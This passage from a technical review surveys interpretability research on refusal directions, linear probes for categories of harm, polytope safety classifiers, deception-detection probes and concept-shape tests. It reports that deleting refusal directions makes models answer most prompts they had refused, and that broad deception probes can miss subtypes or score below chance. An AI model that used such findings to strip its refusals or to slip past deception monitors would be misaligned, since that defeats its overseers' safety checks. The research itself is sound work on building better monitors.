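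This similarity is partly a ceiling effect. At the strength reported for Gemma-2-9B, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones, so the refusal rates could not differ by much. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete questions led to refusal rates of 50% and 47%, no higher than without steering.

Deleting the directions showed clearer differences between them. Deleting the direction for one kind of refusal usually turned only a minority of refusals into answers, while deleting a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 87% into answers in Qwen, 70% in Llama-3-8B and 81% in Gemma.

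A shared direction could explain both results. Suppose each of the 11 directions has length 1, with half of its squared length along a shared direction and the rest specific to that kind of refusal. Any two then have a cosine of 0.5. Deleting one of them leaves half of an activation's component along the shared direction. Deleting their average leaves only 8%, because averaging shrinks the specific parts. If so, Arditi's single direction is a good approximation when the examples used to compute it are varied enough.

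The shared direction explains only some refusals. After Joad and colleagues deleted the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A developer who tested only harmful prompts would miss these remaining refusals.

### Harmful requests and polytopes

Harm also has many subtypes. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes for 55 of them, such as employment scams and weapons. In nearly every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one direction accounted for at least 95% of the probes' combined squared length. But the comparison favoured finding a single dimension of harm. Each probe had to separate one subtype from ordinary prompts, not from other subtypes, so all 55 could rely on whatever distinguishes harmful prompts in general. With only ten prompts per subtype,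 the probes also had little chance to learn finer differences.

When Shah and colleagues deleted each probe's direction and trained a new probe, the new one was still accurate, so one direction didn't contain all the information about harm. But deleting the extra directions didn't improve steering. The model responded safely to 91% of harmful prompts whether they deleted all 55 directions or only the main one, compared with 89% when they deleted none.

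Another approach to detection surrounds safe texts with several flat boundaries. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced this method, called the Safety Polytope. It computes a list of features z from the activation and treats a text as safe only if

φₖ · z ≤ ξₖ for every k

where each vector φₖ and threshold ξₖ define one boundary. The safe region is the part of the space inside all the boundaries.

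Several boundaries are necessary if harmful texts lie on opposite sides of the safe ones. If safe texts are at (0, 0) and two kinds of harm are at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), no single line separates safe from harmful, but the conditions x ≤ 1.5 and −x ≤ 1.5 together do. If the second kind is at (0, 3) instead, the single condition x + y ≤ 1.5 is enough. So several kinds of harm don't by themselves require a polytope.

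Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, trained a separate classifier for each of 14 categories of harm. The original method had needed 20 to 30 boundaries for all the categories together. They report that, with features from a sparse autoencoder, two boundaries were best for 12 categories in Qwen3.5-9B, with accuracies between 95% and 99%. In the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, two boundaries were best for ten categories, but this sometimes reduced accuracy. For child abuse, accuracy fell to 83%, from 93% with five boundaries and random starting directions.

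The comparison starts at two boundaries, so these results don't rule out that a linear probe with one boundary would have done as well. The method also chooses its starting directions by clustering harmful texts, using a score that is undefined for a single cluster.

Replacing the flat boundaries with curved ones (cones) didn't clearly help either. In Qwen3.5-9B, the best cone version averaged 96.7%, while the flat boundaries averaged 97.0% over the 13 categories with results.

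Uehara and colleagues tested only on data like the training data and left testing against deliberate attacks for later work. Performance on unfamiliar data can be much worse. The 55 probes for types of harm averaged 90% on held-out prompts from the same source, but 65% when combined into one detector and tested on new sources.

### What a broad detector can miss

A broad detector can miss a subtype even if every subtype has a clear linear encoding. Suppose there are 14 types of harm, each with its own direction. A harmful text raises the reading along one direction by 4, and each reading has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. A broad probe that adds up all 14 readings also gains only 4, but the standard deviation of its noise grows to √14, or about 3.7. It ranks a random harmful text above a random safe one 78% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a probe matched to the type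 of harm. Checking the 14 readings separately avoids most of this loss, because the largest reading on a safe text is typically only about 1.7.

Deception detectors have a similar problem. A common way to build one is to give a model the same factual statement under two instructions, to be honest or to be deceptive, and train a linear probe to tell the activations apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, started from this method and built other probes with instructions for 16 specific types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. They tested them on ten data sets with Gemma-2-9B.

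They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Probe | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| General deception | 0.689 |
| Best single probe on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each data set | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic because the test results were used to choose among 16 probes. In a fairer test, Natarajan and colleagues generated new data for each type, and the matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16 types. On one data set in which models were under pressure to lie about facts they knew, the general probe scored 0.374, so it tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than dishonest ones. In one such scenario, it flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson. The probe may have detected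 a departure from the assigned role instead of a lie.

Linear probes trained directly on each data set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the general probe's failures don't mean that deception is encoded non-linearly. The general probe used the wrong direction for some kinds of deception. Developers should therefore test a broad detector on each subtype they care about, since it can have a good average and still perform worse than chance on one of them.

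More specific detectors aren't always necessary. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and several other types of deception gave highly correlated scores, so one could often replace another. A good detector also may not provide a good steering vector. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports this for deception, and edits often failed across domains where hierarchy probes still worked.

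### Testing a shape on new examples

A shape fitted to a concept should contain new examples of that concept and exclude everything else. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) measure both in *Capsule Lens*. Their shape, the capsule, contains all activations within a certain angle of the concept's average direction and within a certain range of lengths. They fit it to 50 examples and test it on 50 others.

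Coverage is the share of new examples inside the capsule. Separation compares this with the share of non-examples inside:

separation = examples inside / (examples inside + non-examples inside)

Coverage averaged 94%, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B, separation was only 0.566 (0.5 means no separation) for concepts based on human-labelled categories of meaning. At 94% coverage, this implies that the typical capsule also contained about 72% of the non-examples. Separation was higher, at 0.786, for concepts based on particular words, which corresponds to about 26% of non-examples. This difference doesn't show that specific concepts have a simpler geometry than broad ones, because repeated occurrences of the same word are easier to group.

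The offset may explain much of the overlap, because capsules measure angles from the origin and activations often share a large component. If mammals are at (10, 1) and birds at (10, −1), their directions are only 11° apart, but after subtracting the average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions.

The test is more useful than the capsule because it would work for any region with a definite boundary, including the triangles and tetrahedra that earlier studies fitted to kinds of animal. It would also show when a shape covers new examples only because it covers nearly everything. Tang and colleagues use the same number of examples for each concept, so applying their test to "animal", "bird" and "robin" would remove one of the main biases in comparing broad and specific concepts.
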